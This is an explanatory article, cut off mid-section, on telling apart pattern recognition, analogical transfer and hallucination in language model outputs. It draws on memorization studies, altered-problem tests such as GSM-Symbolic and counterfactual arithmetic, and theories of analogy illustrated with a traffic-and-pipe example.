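# Telling apart pattern recognition, analogical transfer and hallucination in language model outputs

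## How a language model answers and what the three terms mean

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers nearly always read well, but the model can produce similar-sounding answers in quite different ways. It may have matched the question to something repeated many times in its training text (pattern recognition). It may have applied a structure from one subject to another, as a student does when thinking of electric current as flowing water (analogical transfer). Or it may have produced a plausible statement that nothing supports (hallucination). Readers see only the finished text, so they need some knowledge of how it was produced to tell these apart.

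### What training leaves behind

Developers start from an enormous collection of text and cut it into tokens: short units, often a common word or a piece of a rarer one. The model itself is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text. The training software then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Repeated over the whole collection, this amounts to searching for parameters $\theta$ that make

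$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

as small as possible, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the training text. No term in this formula stands for truth. If the collection contains a false sentence, training pushes the model towards predicting it exactly as it would a true one.

Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers also published the training data, illustrates the scale of language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the smaller model's pretraining text at about 23.7 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

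A model can memorise only a small part of this text, although, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), people commonly understand pretraining as encouraging it to memorise all of it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models could retain by training them on random data, which contain no patterns to exploit. It estimates that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, but if the figure carries over to a model with 7 billion, that model could store roughly 3 gigabytes, several thousand times less than the text. Text compresses well, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still far too wide for the parameters to hold a copy.

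The parameters hold a mixture of passages stored word for word, many facts that recur across documents, and regularities such as grammar or the usual shape of a proof, which take little room to store relative to the amount of text they cover. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until their capacity is full, then memorise individual examples less and begin to generalise. The boundary between remembering and generalising isn't clean. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of these models, reports work showing that models can assemble a memory from several partly overlapping passages. It also notes that the internal mechanisms remain elusive. Nobody can look up a fact in the parameters the way they would in a database.

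### From probabilities to an answer

When a user asks something, the model takes the tokens of the question and computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest rule, which always takes the most probable token. The main alternative is sampling, where the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens.

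Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02 (invented figures). At a temperature of 1, sampling yields Sydney about one time in twelve. At 0.5, more of the probability goes to Canberra, and Sydney comes up less than one time in a hundred. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that softmax gives every candidate token some positive probability, so the chance of Sydney never drops to zero.

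*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against treating token probabilities as probabilities about the world, so the 0.90 may not measure the model's degree of belief that Canberra is the capital. One difficulty is that the sentence could also continue with "the city of" or "not Sydney", and those continuations take a share of the probability. A low figure for "Canberra" might therefore reflect only a choice of phrasing.

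A freshly pretrained model continues documents but is not yet very good at answering people. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that this is the same next-token training as before, on a much smaller and better dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training process rewards the good ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, from automatic checks in subjects like mathematics and programming. All the post-training of the Olmo 3 family used about 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of the pretraining total, which suggests that most of the factual content is in place before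 fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning does change how the model uses that content, including whether it answers or abstains (declines or says it doesn't know). It also teaches many recent models to write out intermediate steps before the answer, generating them token by token like all their other text.

Nothing in this process ties fluency to truth, so a model can write very well about things it has learned almost nothing about. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast learnable patterns such as grammar and spelling, where pretrained models make few errors, with one-off details such as birthdays, where they make many. Nearly every sentence in the training text shows the model how grammar works, but only a handful of passages, perhaps none, contain a particular fact about a particular person.

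*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes an example of false claims written in flawless grammar. A model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, gave one correct sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital. After further training, it gave the same sentence and added that Canberra was the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with over 3 million people. Canberra is an inland city in the south-east with roughly half a million. Explanations are no more reliable than descriptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system without intermediate reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified that answer against each clue.

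### Three questions

Almost any model can name the capital of Australia. Capitals appear often in training text, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate about them. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is". Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 per cent or more of the capitals. Such recall is an example of *pattern recognition*, which means answering by matching the question to facts or problem types well represented in the training data. A question is in the model's *familiar range*, or "in-distribution" in technical papers, if it resembles the training data closely enough for this matching to work.

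Familiarity can also pull the wrong way. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) records a small model working out which city the Sydney Opera House is in. Along the way it wrote that Sydney "is the capital", presumably because text about Australia mentions Sydney so often. (It then placed the Opera House in Petersham.)

Someone who had never seen a traffic jam could work out what happens where a road narrows by thinking of water in a pipe. Cars correspond to water, the width of the road to the width of the pipe, and cars per hour to litres per second. In both cases, whatever enters a stretch must either leave it or pile up. If 3,000 cars an hour arrive at a narrow section that lets 1,800 through, the queue grows by 1,200 cars an hour. *Analogical transfer* means carrying relations from a source domain, here the pipe, to a target domain, here the road,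 to infer something about the target. The relation between inflow, outflow and accumulation carries over, while the wetness of water is irrelevant. The comparison could also lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that cars speed up in the narrow section as water does.

A model can give the right answer about the queue without making any such comparison. Its training text surely includes many passages about bottlenecks, including those in pipes, and the model could be repeating what they say.

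The last question asks for the birthday of a little-known person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each reply was a possible birthday in the requested format, although the model could have declined to answer. As a working definition, *hallucination* is content stated as fact without support. Many researchers reserve the word for statements that are also false. These three dates fit both definitions, but the difference matters in other cases.

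### Origin and support

Pattern recognition and analogical transfer describe an answer's *origin*, meaning how the model came to it. Hallucination means the answer lacks *support*, which is whatever justifies it, such as a source text, a record, a valid derivation or a measurement. Every answer has an origin, and we can always ask what supports it, so the labels can overlap. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital because the two names often occur together, the answer comes from pattern recognition and is also a hallucination.

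| Origin | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Canberra is the capital of Australia; any atlas confirms it. | Sydney is the capital, from its strong association with Australia. |
| Transfer from another domain | A queue grows when cars arrive faster than they can pass, as with water; counting cars confirms it. | Cars speed up where the road narrows, because water does. |
| Guess | A guessed birthday that turns out to match the birth record. | A guessed birthday that no record bears out. |

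Definitions of hallucination disagree about whether to include lucky guesses, such as a guessed birth date that happens to be correct. Before anyone checks, the correct date looks as plausible as a wrong one. Finding the birth record gives us good reason to believe the date, but that reason comes entirely from the record.

A correct answer does not show how the model produced it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that on standard test questions, a model can name a logical fallacy correctly either because it worked through the argument or because the textbook definition was in its training data. A wrong answer does not show this either, since the model may be accurately repeating a false statement from its training text. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucinated facts, traced false claims back to training text and sorted them by whether the text contained the correct fact, an incorrect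 one, or neither.

The origin of an answer can change when the same question is worded differently. Fouilhé and colleagues also put a false statement before the question, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and tested whether models answered from memory or from the prompt. Just rewording the question shifted reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. A single answer can also mix origins. In the Canberra passage, the opening sentence looks like recall and the population figure looks like a guess, so the labels should apply to individual claims rather than whole answers.

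Whether an output is supported depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats hallucination as a mismatch between an output and a reference world. In one of its examples, a model names the capital of Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, although the document supplied with the question states that the place is fictional and has no real capital. The answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, regardless of how the model produced it.

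The distinction is hardest to apply to cases that the training data never covered. Xu and colleagues observe that a confident claim about an unseen case may be a valid inference or a hallucination, and they separate reusable rules from arbitrary facts, which a model has to memorise one at a time. A model that has learned how queues form can make a valid inference about queues on a road that opened last week. If the same model is asked for the birthday of someone absent from its training text, it can apply general knowledge about birthdays, such as that a date has a day and a month, but it has no rule for working out the right date. Its answer can still sound as confident as its claim about the road.

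## Pattern recognition within familiar material

In pattern recognition, a language model can match a string of words, as when it recites the opening of a sonnet, or a fact, as when it names Canberra as Australia's capital. It can also match a type of problem or a set of neighbouring cases. The distinction matters because each kind of match fails under different conditions.

### From exact wording to nearby cases

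*Verbatim memorization* means reproducing training text word for word. Researchers need a rule for when a passage counts as memorized, because a model can reproduce almost any sentence if the prompt already contains most of it. Gan and colleagues describe one rule, which counts a passage as memorized if a prompt much shorter than the passage makes the model produce it. Repetition in the training text causes much of this memorization, and larger models memorize more.

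*Factual memorization* means retaining the content of training text in a form the model can restate. A model that has memorized the capital of Australia this way can give it in answer to many wordings of the question, including wordings that no document contains. According to work covered in the same survey, the number of facts a model can hold grows roughly in proportion to its size.

A model can also recognise a type of problem. "Ana has 4,817 marbles and gives away 352" has probably never appeared in training text, but thousands of problems like it have. The model can apply the familiar template (subtracting the number given away from the starting number) and fill in the new numbers. This works as long as the problem has the structure its wording suggests.

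*Interpolation* means working out a new case from known cases around it. Someone who knows that a ten-minute taxi ride costs £15 and a twenty-minute ride costs £25 might guess £20 for fifteen minutes without knowing how the meter works. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained very small models on addition and subtraction with the digits 0 to 9, but withheld every problem that combined a 5 with a 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, answered the withheld problems correctly in all 40 attempts. Three larger models failed all 40, although they correctly answered every problem they had seen. These models had enough room to memorize the answers from training, and apparently did.

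The smallest model hadn't learned arithmetic in general either. It could fill gaps in the table, but when Barron and White extended the numbers to 19, it got none of the new additions right and under 5 per cent of the new subtractions. Even the largest of the four models had under 11 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the smaller Olmo 3 model, so we can't infer from this result how a commercial model adds. It does show that two models can give the same correct answers to familiar problems despite having learned quite different things.

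### The edge of the familiar range

The wording of the problem about Ana's marbles is unfamiliar, but the type of problem is very familiar, so the question of whether a model has "seen this before" may not have a single answer. Some researchers have tried to settle the question with geometry.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) treats every example as a point in space, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The *convex hull* of the training data is the smallest region without dents that contains all its points. For pins on a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new example counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

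With few dimensions, most new points fall inside. With many, almost none do, because a point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than the training data in even one direction, and every added dimension creates more directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that holds as $d$ grows large: a new point will almost certainly fall outside unless the number of training points $N$ satisfies

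$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

As a rough guide, this means about 50 points for 20 dimensions, but about 11 trillion for 100. A small colour photograph has over 3,000 dimensions.

The same thing happened with real images, even after a trained network had converted them into its internal description. With 10 numbers from that description, 90 per cent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 26 per cent did, and with 30, 1 per cent. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models are almost always extrapolating and that, since they perform well, extrapolation does not indicate a problem.

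The main reply is that they measured in the wrong space. If two towns lie on a bending road, their convex hull is the straight line between them, so the villages along the bend are outside it, even though any driver would say they lie between the towns. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) looked for a more suitable space. Its image classifiers described each image with 128 numbers just before their final decision, and a second network could compress these to eight or even four with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. Hull membership was also a poor predictor of whether the classifier was right, and closeness to training examples was a better one.

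*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) fits this reply. It reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, lay outside the convex hull of the training set, but not very far outside.

Balestriero and colleagues are right that nearly every new input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, so the hull cannot separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Closeness to the training data looks more useful, but all of this work concerns images, and there is no agreed way to measure how close one question is to another. Closeness may not be the right measure for language, because models add better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use often, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to base ten but rare in text.

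### Changing one word in a riddle

An *altered-problem test* changes a familiar problem so that a memorised answer or template no longer works but real understanding still would. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs this with a version in which he leaves on Monday. Monday is three days after Friday, so the answer requires only counting the days.

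A model may solve the original riddle by recalling a stored solution or by working out that "Friday" could be a name, and its reply is the same either way. On the Monday version, a model that counts the days will answer that the dates add up, while one that matches the wording will probably mention the horse.

The pair is a good test because the altered version is easier than the original, so added difficulty cannot explain a failure. The wrong answer is also evidence of where it came from. A confused model could make many different mistakes, but it is hard to see why it would mention a horse called Friday unless it had learned the original riddle.

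Even so, one such answer isn't proof. Both versions end by asking how this is possible, which suggests that something needs explaining and may lead a cooperative reader to look for a trick. A horse called Friday is also consistent with the Monday version, though unnecessary. *The Riddle Riddle* tests both people and models on 30 pairs, which makes it possible to check how far the wording alone misleads a reader.

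*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered famous logic and mathematics puzzles to make them trivial. Models that excelled at the originals tended to fail the trivial versions, making errors traceable to the originals. As a control, the paper also tested the same models on differently worded problems that needed the same logic, which they could solve. They therefore had the ability, and the familiar wording seems to have triggered the wrong template. This is about as strong as evidence from altered problems gets, at least for the models of mid-2025.

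### New rules for old tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of whole tasks rather than the wording of single questions. For example, 34 + 28 is 62 in base ten but 63 in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 4 + 8 leaves 3 and carries 1. The method is the same, and anyone who understands carrying can adapt it. Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks and tested four models on them. The table shows some results for the strongest model, GPT-4, when prompted to think step by step.

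| Task | Usual rule (% correct) | Altered rule (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2 in base ten | 38.6 in base nine |
| Working out what a program does | 73.5 with lists numbered from 0 | 24.8 with lists numbered from 1 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | 87.8 | 53.6 with knights and bishops swapped |
| Logical deduction | 98.8 with mostly true premises | 82.7 with premises rewritten to defy common sense |
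| Completing a set in the card game SET | 100 | 61 with one rule inverted |

The chess figure is close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. A model might do badly simply because it has not understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each rule. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given number, and GPT-4 got 90 per cent right. It mostly understood base nine but could not reliably add in it.

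Still, 38.6 per cent is far more than a model could score by reciting base-ten sums. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88.4 per cent in base nine. A pure lookup table would not improve like that, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that one model can both reason and recite. They also point out that the altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves, since sums in base nine tend to have more digits and base eleven needs an extra symbol. The riddles have less of this problem. But some altered rules surely appear in training text too, so the real gap for unfamiliar rules would be larger.

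### School mathematics with new numbers

In the best-known altered-problem test, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular public test of word problems for schoolchildren, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting questions to 25 models. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.0 per cent on the original questions to 94.9 on the new ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 96.0 to 92.7, and the small open model Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0 to 79.1.

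Mirzadeh and colleagues took the general decline as a sign that models match problems to solutions seen in training, but the statistical evidence is weak. A model whose true score is 87 per cent can easily score three or four points higher or lower on 100 questions by chance. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models, accounting for differences in question difficulty, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of the remaining cases. If a model gets 48 − 35 right but 4,817 − 352 wrong, it has a problem with arithmetic, and the error is weak evidence about whether it recognised the question.

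The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* had already used *GSM-Symbolic* as its example of work that lacks statistical rigor. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critique's assumptions, which they don't share. A small effect is still possible, because 100 questions are too few to detect one.

Accuracy fell much further in a second experiment in *GSM-Symbolic*, which added remarks to the problems that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With remarks of this sort, GPT-4o scored 63.1 per cent, o1-preview 77.4 and the small model Phi-3-mini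 18.0.

These drops are too large for chance to explain, but the remarks may have been ambiguous. People usually mention a detail like the size of five kiwis for a reason, so a model might infer that the small ones shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post from March 2026, tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered questions, so the new test used 945 remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. These produced a drop similar to the original. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the remarks as truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost between zero and two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

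That is good evidence that current models can ignore a clearly irrelevant remark in a school problem, but weaker evidence that ambiguity explained the original result. A language model did the sorting, and the remarks most likely to mislead one model may be the ones that another labels as relevant. GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent of the remarks and a second model kept 36 per cent, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is uncertain.

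Some of the original errors are also hard to excuse. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year and asks what the buyer should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed two small models eight worked examples whose solutions ignored such a remark, and neither model improved. For those models at least, automatically using any number that appears seems a better explanation than a thoughtful reading of the question.

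### Removing the right answer from a medical exam

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The reasoning is that a model that works out the diagnosis or treatment will choose the new option because its answer is missing, while a model that matches the symptoms to a familiar answer will pick something else.

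All six models lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's correct answers fell from 63 to 57 out of 68, o3-mini's from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 55 to 29. The first two, which are reasoning models that write out long intermediate steps, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues see the declines as a sign that the models rely on patterns.

But the altered exam is also harder. Candidates must be sure that every remaining option is wrong, whereas the original only requires them to see that one option is better than the others. In medicine, the second-best treatment is often defensible. No doctors sat both versions, so nobody knows how many marks a competent human would lose. A fall from 55 to 29 is a good reason not to rely on that model's exam score, whatever the cause, but it is weaker evidence of mere recognition than a failure on a riddle that has become easier. The models date from 2024 and early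 2025, so the figures do not measure current models.

### What a lower score can mean

Lack of knowledge can produce the same drop as memorization. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight models that write and analyse computer code by making small, increasingly strong changes to the prompt. If $m_j$ is the model's average score at level $j$ of these changes, its sensitivity is the largest fall from one level to the next:

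$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j \,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

As a text is altered, a model's performance should drop abruptly if it memorised the text and gradually if it understands it. In one illustration, GPT-4o's ability to complete a Shakespeare poem fell abruptly as the text became more garbled, whereas its performance on a recent BBC article declined slowly. But Djiré and colleagues note that high sensitivity to changes can also mean that the model never learned enough to handle the changed version. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that already scores badly on the original has little room to get worse.

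Passing an altered-problem test isn't conclusive either. Once the Monday riddle has been published, later models may train on it and memorise its answer, "the dates simply add up". Researchers can reduce this risk by generating fresh versions, as *GSM-Symbolic* does. New numbers rule out memorised answers, but a model can still succeed by filling in a familiar template.

### Falsehoods that many people repeat

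Many web pages credit Albert Einstein with saying that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results, but there is no record that he said it. If a user asks who said it and a model answers "Einstein", the answer comes from a very pure form of pattern recognition, because the question is well within familiar material and the model repeats the name given in its training text.

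The answer has no support, however, because most of those pages copied the claim from one another, and a thousand of them are no better as evidence than one. Each copy still pushes the model a little further towards "Einstein" during training. Under the working definition, the answer is therefore both recognition and hallucination. A definition that compared answers only with the training text would not count it as a hallucination.

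An altered-problem test would not catch this error. The model would probably give the same name however the question was worded, which would look like solid knowledge. But the training text also includes pages that debunk the quotation, and the wording may affect which pages the model follows. "Did Einstein really say this?" sounds like a debunking article, while "Einstein quote about insanity" sounds like a list of quotations.

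Learned beliefs can also interfere when the prompt asks the model to set them aside. In the deduction task, Wu and colleagues found that models did better when the premises were true in the real world and when the correct verdict matched the model's belief about the conclusion, though neither should matter in a test of logic. They also cite McKenzie and colleagues, who found in 2023 that larger models sometimes did worse on tasks that contradicted their training text, because they relied on that text more heavily.

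### Whether the term explains anything

Critics object that the term "pattern matching" covers too much. *GSM-Symbolic* attributes models' errors to pattern matching but acknowledges that models can match abstract reasoning steps as well as words. A student who recognises a quadratic equation and applies the formula does that too. If the term is this broad, no result could show that a model isn't pattern matching, because any success or failure can be explained by whether the model matched the right pattern.

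In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that the phrase "pattern matching" describes what training rewards but not the procedure the model ends up using. Kelly compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. This is a fair criticism of how people often use the phrase. It is weaker when they specify what the model is matching, because each kind of match predicts a different pattern of success and failure.

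| What the model matches | It should still succeed when | It should fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | the prompt repeats the start of the passage | small changes garble the passage |
| A stored fact | someone rewords the question | the training text lacks the fact or has it wrong |
| A problem template | names and numbers change | a familiar wording hides a different problem |
| Neighbouring cases | the new case lies among known ones | the new case lies far from them |

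These predictions have content because they could be wrong. They describe only behaviour, though, so two models with different internal procedures could fit the same row. A model that added correctly in any base and at any length would fit none of the rows. Someone could still call its method pattern matching, but the label would not predict any mistakes.

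## What analogical transfer is and when it is sound

Pattern recognition works because a new question resembles old ones, whereas analogical transfer can work even when the two subjects look nothing alike. Water and cars have few properties in common, yet someone who understands pipes can draw both useful and false conclusions about roads.

### Relations rather than appearances

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, gave the most influential account of how people interpret an analogy. Each domain contains objects and two kinds of facts about them. An *attribute* describes one object, such as the sun being yellow. A *relation* connects two or more, such as a planet revolving around the sun. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they pair the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. They then drop the attributes, so nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow,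 and try to keep the relations. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are objects in the source and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their partners in the target, then

$$R(b_1, b_2) \;\rightarrow\; R(t_1, t_2)$$

People carry over only some relations when they draw an analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but people apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner explains this with the *systematicity principle*, which says that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass belongs to such a system because it affects which body revolves around the other. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it, whereas temperature plays no part in that system.

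A *candidate inference* is a conclusion about the target that someone draws by completing the pattern from the source. Gentner, for example, compares heat to water. Water flows out of a punctured vessel, so if heat corresponds to water and a house to the vessel, heat should flow out through a gap in the wall. If the vessel also has a lid, people are less likely to carry that fact over, because it is not part of a causal chain.

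These rules depend only on how the facts connect, and Gentner treats the plausibility of the resulting inference separately. The same procedure can therefore produce both true and false conclusions.

A common criticism, made by Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, is that the theory assumes someone has already described both domains in terms of the relevant relations. In one of their puzzles, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "bee" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The answer for "human" is two asterisks, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs and asterisks mark mammals. Most of the difficulty is in finding those two features among everything a person knows about horses.

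### Finding an analogy and using it

Psychologists distinguish *retrieval*, remembering a useful source, from *mapping*, working out which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the new problem. The classic evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), which asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when surgery is impossible. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither.

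Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but mines on them will explode if a large force passes. The general sends small groups down different roads, timed to arrive together. The matching solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives the full dose.

With a hint that the story might help, 76 per cent of students proposed this solution, at least in part, compared with 8 per cent of those who read no story. A third group read a story with the same solution but a less similar problem, in which a general splits up his army to stage an impressive parade, and 49 per cent of them succeeded.

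Even the fortress story does not match perfectly. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves destroy healthy tissue. Gick and Holyoak point out that this mismatch disappears if both problems are described more abstractly, as cases where full force cannot be used along a single route. But a description that is too abstract leaves out the solution. One student, who had read a version in which the general discovers an unmined road, concluded only that the general had extra information and the doctor might need some too.

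Students did much worse when nobody told them to use the story. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, the success rate was 10 per cent without a story, 30 per cent with one and 75 per cent with either a hint or more than one analogous problem. Many people apparently had a usable analogy in memory but didn't notice it, so someone who misses a solution may still be able to map the analogy. A prompt such as "think of traffic as water" supplies the analogy, so a good answer to it is evidence of mapping but not of retrieval.

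*Near transfer* carries a method between similar problems, often within one subject, while *far transfer* connects subjects with little surface resemblance. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that novices in statistics and programming often use one example problem as a guide to another, but that spontaneous transfer between dissimilar domains is much rarer. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment that tested retrieval using popular films people had already seen. When a new situation resembled a film both on the surface and in structure, 70 per cent of people used the film to build an argument, compared with 30 per cent when the surface resemblance was low. Experts are better at retrieving cases that share only a structure.

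There is no sharp line between near transfer and pattern recognition. Applying a familiar subtraction template to a new problem about marbles could count as either. The traffic example is more clearly transfer, because a person who knows only about pipes has no stored template for cars.

### Where the pipe analogy breaks

When water flows steadily through a full pipe, the same volume must pass every point each second. If $A$ is the pipe's cross-sectional area and $v$ is the water's speed, then

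$$A_1 v_1 = A_2 v_2$$

Halving the area therefore doubles the speed. Suppose that 3,000 cars an hour travel at 100 km/h on a two-lane road that narrows to one lane. If cars correspond to water and lanes to cross-section, the cars should speed up to 200 km/h.

The equation leaves something out because, for water, it makes no difference. The full version includes density, $\rho$:

$$\rho_1 A_1 v_1 = \rho_2 A_2 v_2$$

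Water is almost incompressible, so its density is the same on both sides and cancels. Traffic density, the number of cars per kilometre of lane, can change a great deal, so knowing that cars don't vanish is not enough to work out their speed.

The missing information is how closely drivers follow each other. If they pass a given point at least two seconds apart, one lane can carry at most 1,800 cars an hour, whatever the speed. The pipe's answer would require a car every 1.2 seconds. Driving faster wouldn't help, because drivers would leave longer gaps. These invented but realistic figures show the difference:

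| Stretch of road | Lanes | Cars per km of lane | Speed (km/h) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 2 | 15 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Narrow section, as the pipe predicts | 1 | 15 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Queue before the narrow section | 2 | 50 | 18 | 1,800 |
| Narrow section, with two-second gaps | 1 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |

Cars slow from 100 km/h to 18 in the queue, then speed up to 60 in the narrow section. They speed up as the gaps between them widen, and water in a full pipe cannot spread out like that. So the speed-up does not support the pipe analogy, though it may look as if it does because it happens where the road narrows. The cars are also still slower in the narrow section than they were on the open road.

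Conservation does carry over, which is why the queue grows by 1,200 cars an hour. A full, rigid pipe has no room for extra water, so a funnel is a better source for this part of the argument. If water pours into a funnel faster than it drains, the level rises.

Someone could have spotted the problem without measuring any traffic. The derivation for the pipe assumes that nothing disappears, that the flow is steady and that density is constant. The last assumption is unsafe for cars, which pack more closely in a full car park than on an open road. That is enough to reject the prediction of 200 km/h, although finding the real speed takes knowledge of how people drive.

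### Criteria for a good analogical argument

An analogy can be unsound even when the two domains share a lot of structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

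A closer match can even make a conclusion less plausible. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Present-day Mars is also frozen, so it matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold makes survival harder, so ancient Mars was probably more habitable.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements in 1966. She required the domains to share observable similarities, as echoes and reflected light do. This excludes analogies in mathematics, where there may be nothing to observe. She also required the known similarities to be causally linked, within the source, to the feature being inferred. Benjamin Franklin's prediction that pointed metal rods would attract lightning was reasonable, but it does not meet this causal requirement. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory,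 such as colour and the ability to melt metals, but he knew of no causal link between them and the attraction to points.

Hesse's last requirement was that the target not be known to lack any essential property of the source. Physicists had used fluid flow to develop a theory of heat, and she held that the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat is not conserved. The encyclopedia objects that what counts as essential depends on the argument. In the traffic analogy, constant density is essential to the conclusion about speed but irrelevant to the one about the queue, so rejecting the whole analogy would discard a sound inference along with a bad one.

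The philosopher Paul Bartha's account, from 2010, judges each argument separately. It has two conditions:

- **Prior association:** in the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred.
- **Potential for generalisation:** there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference standing in the way.

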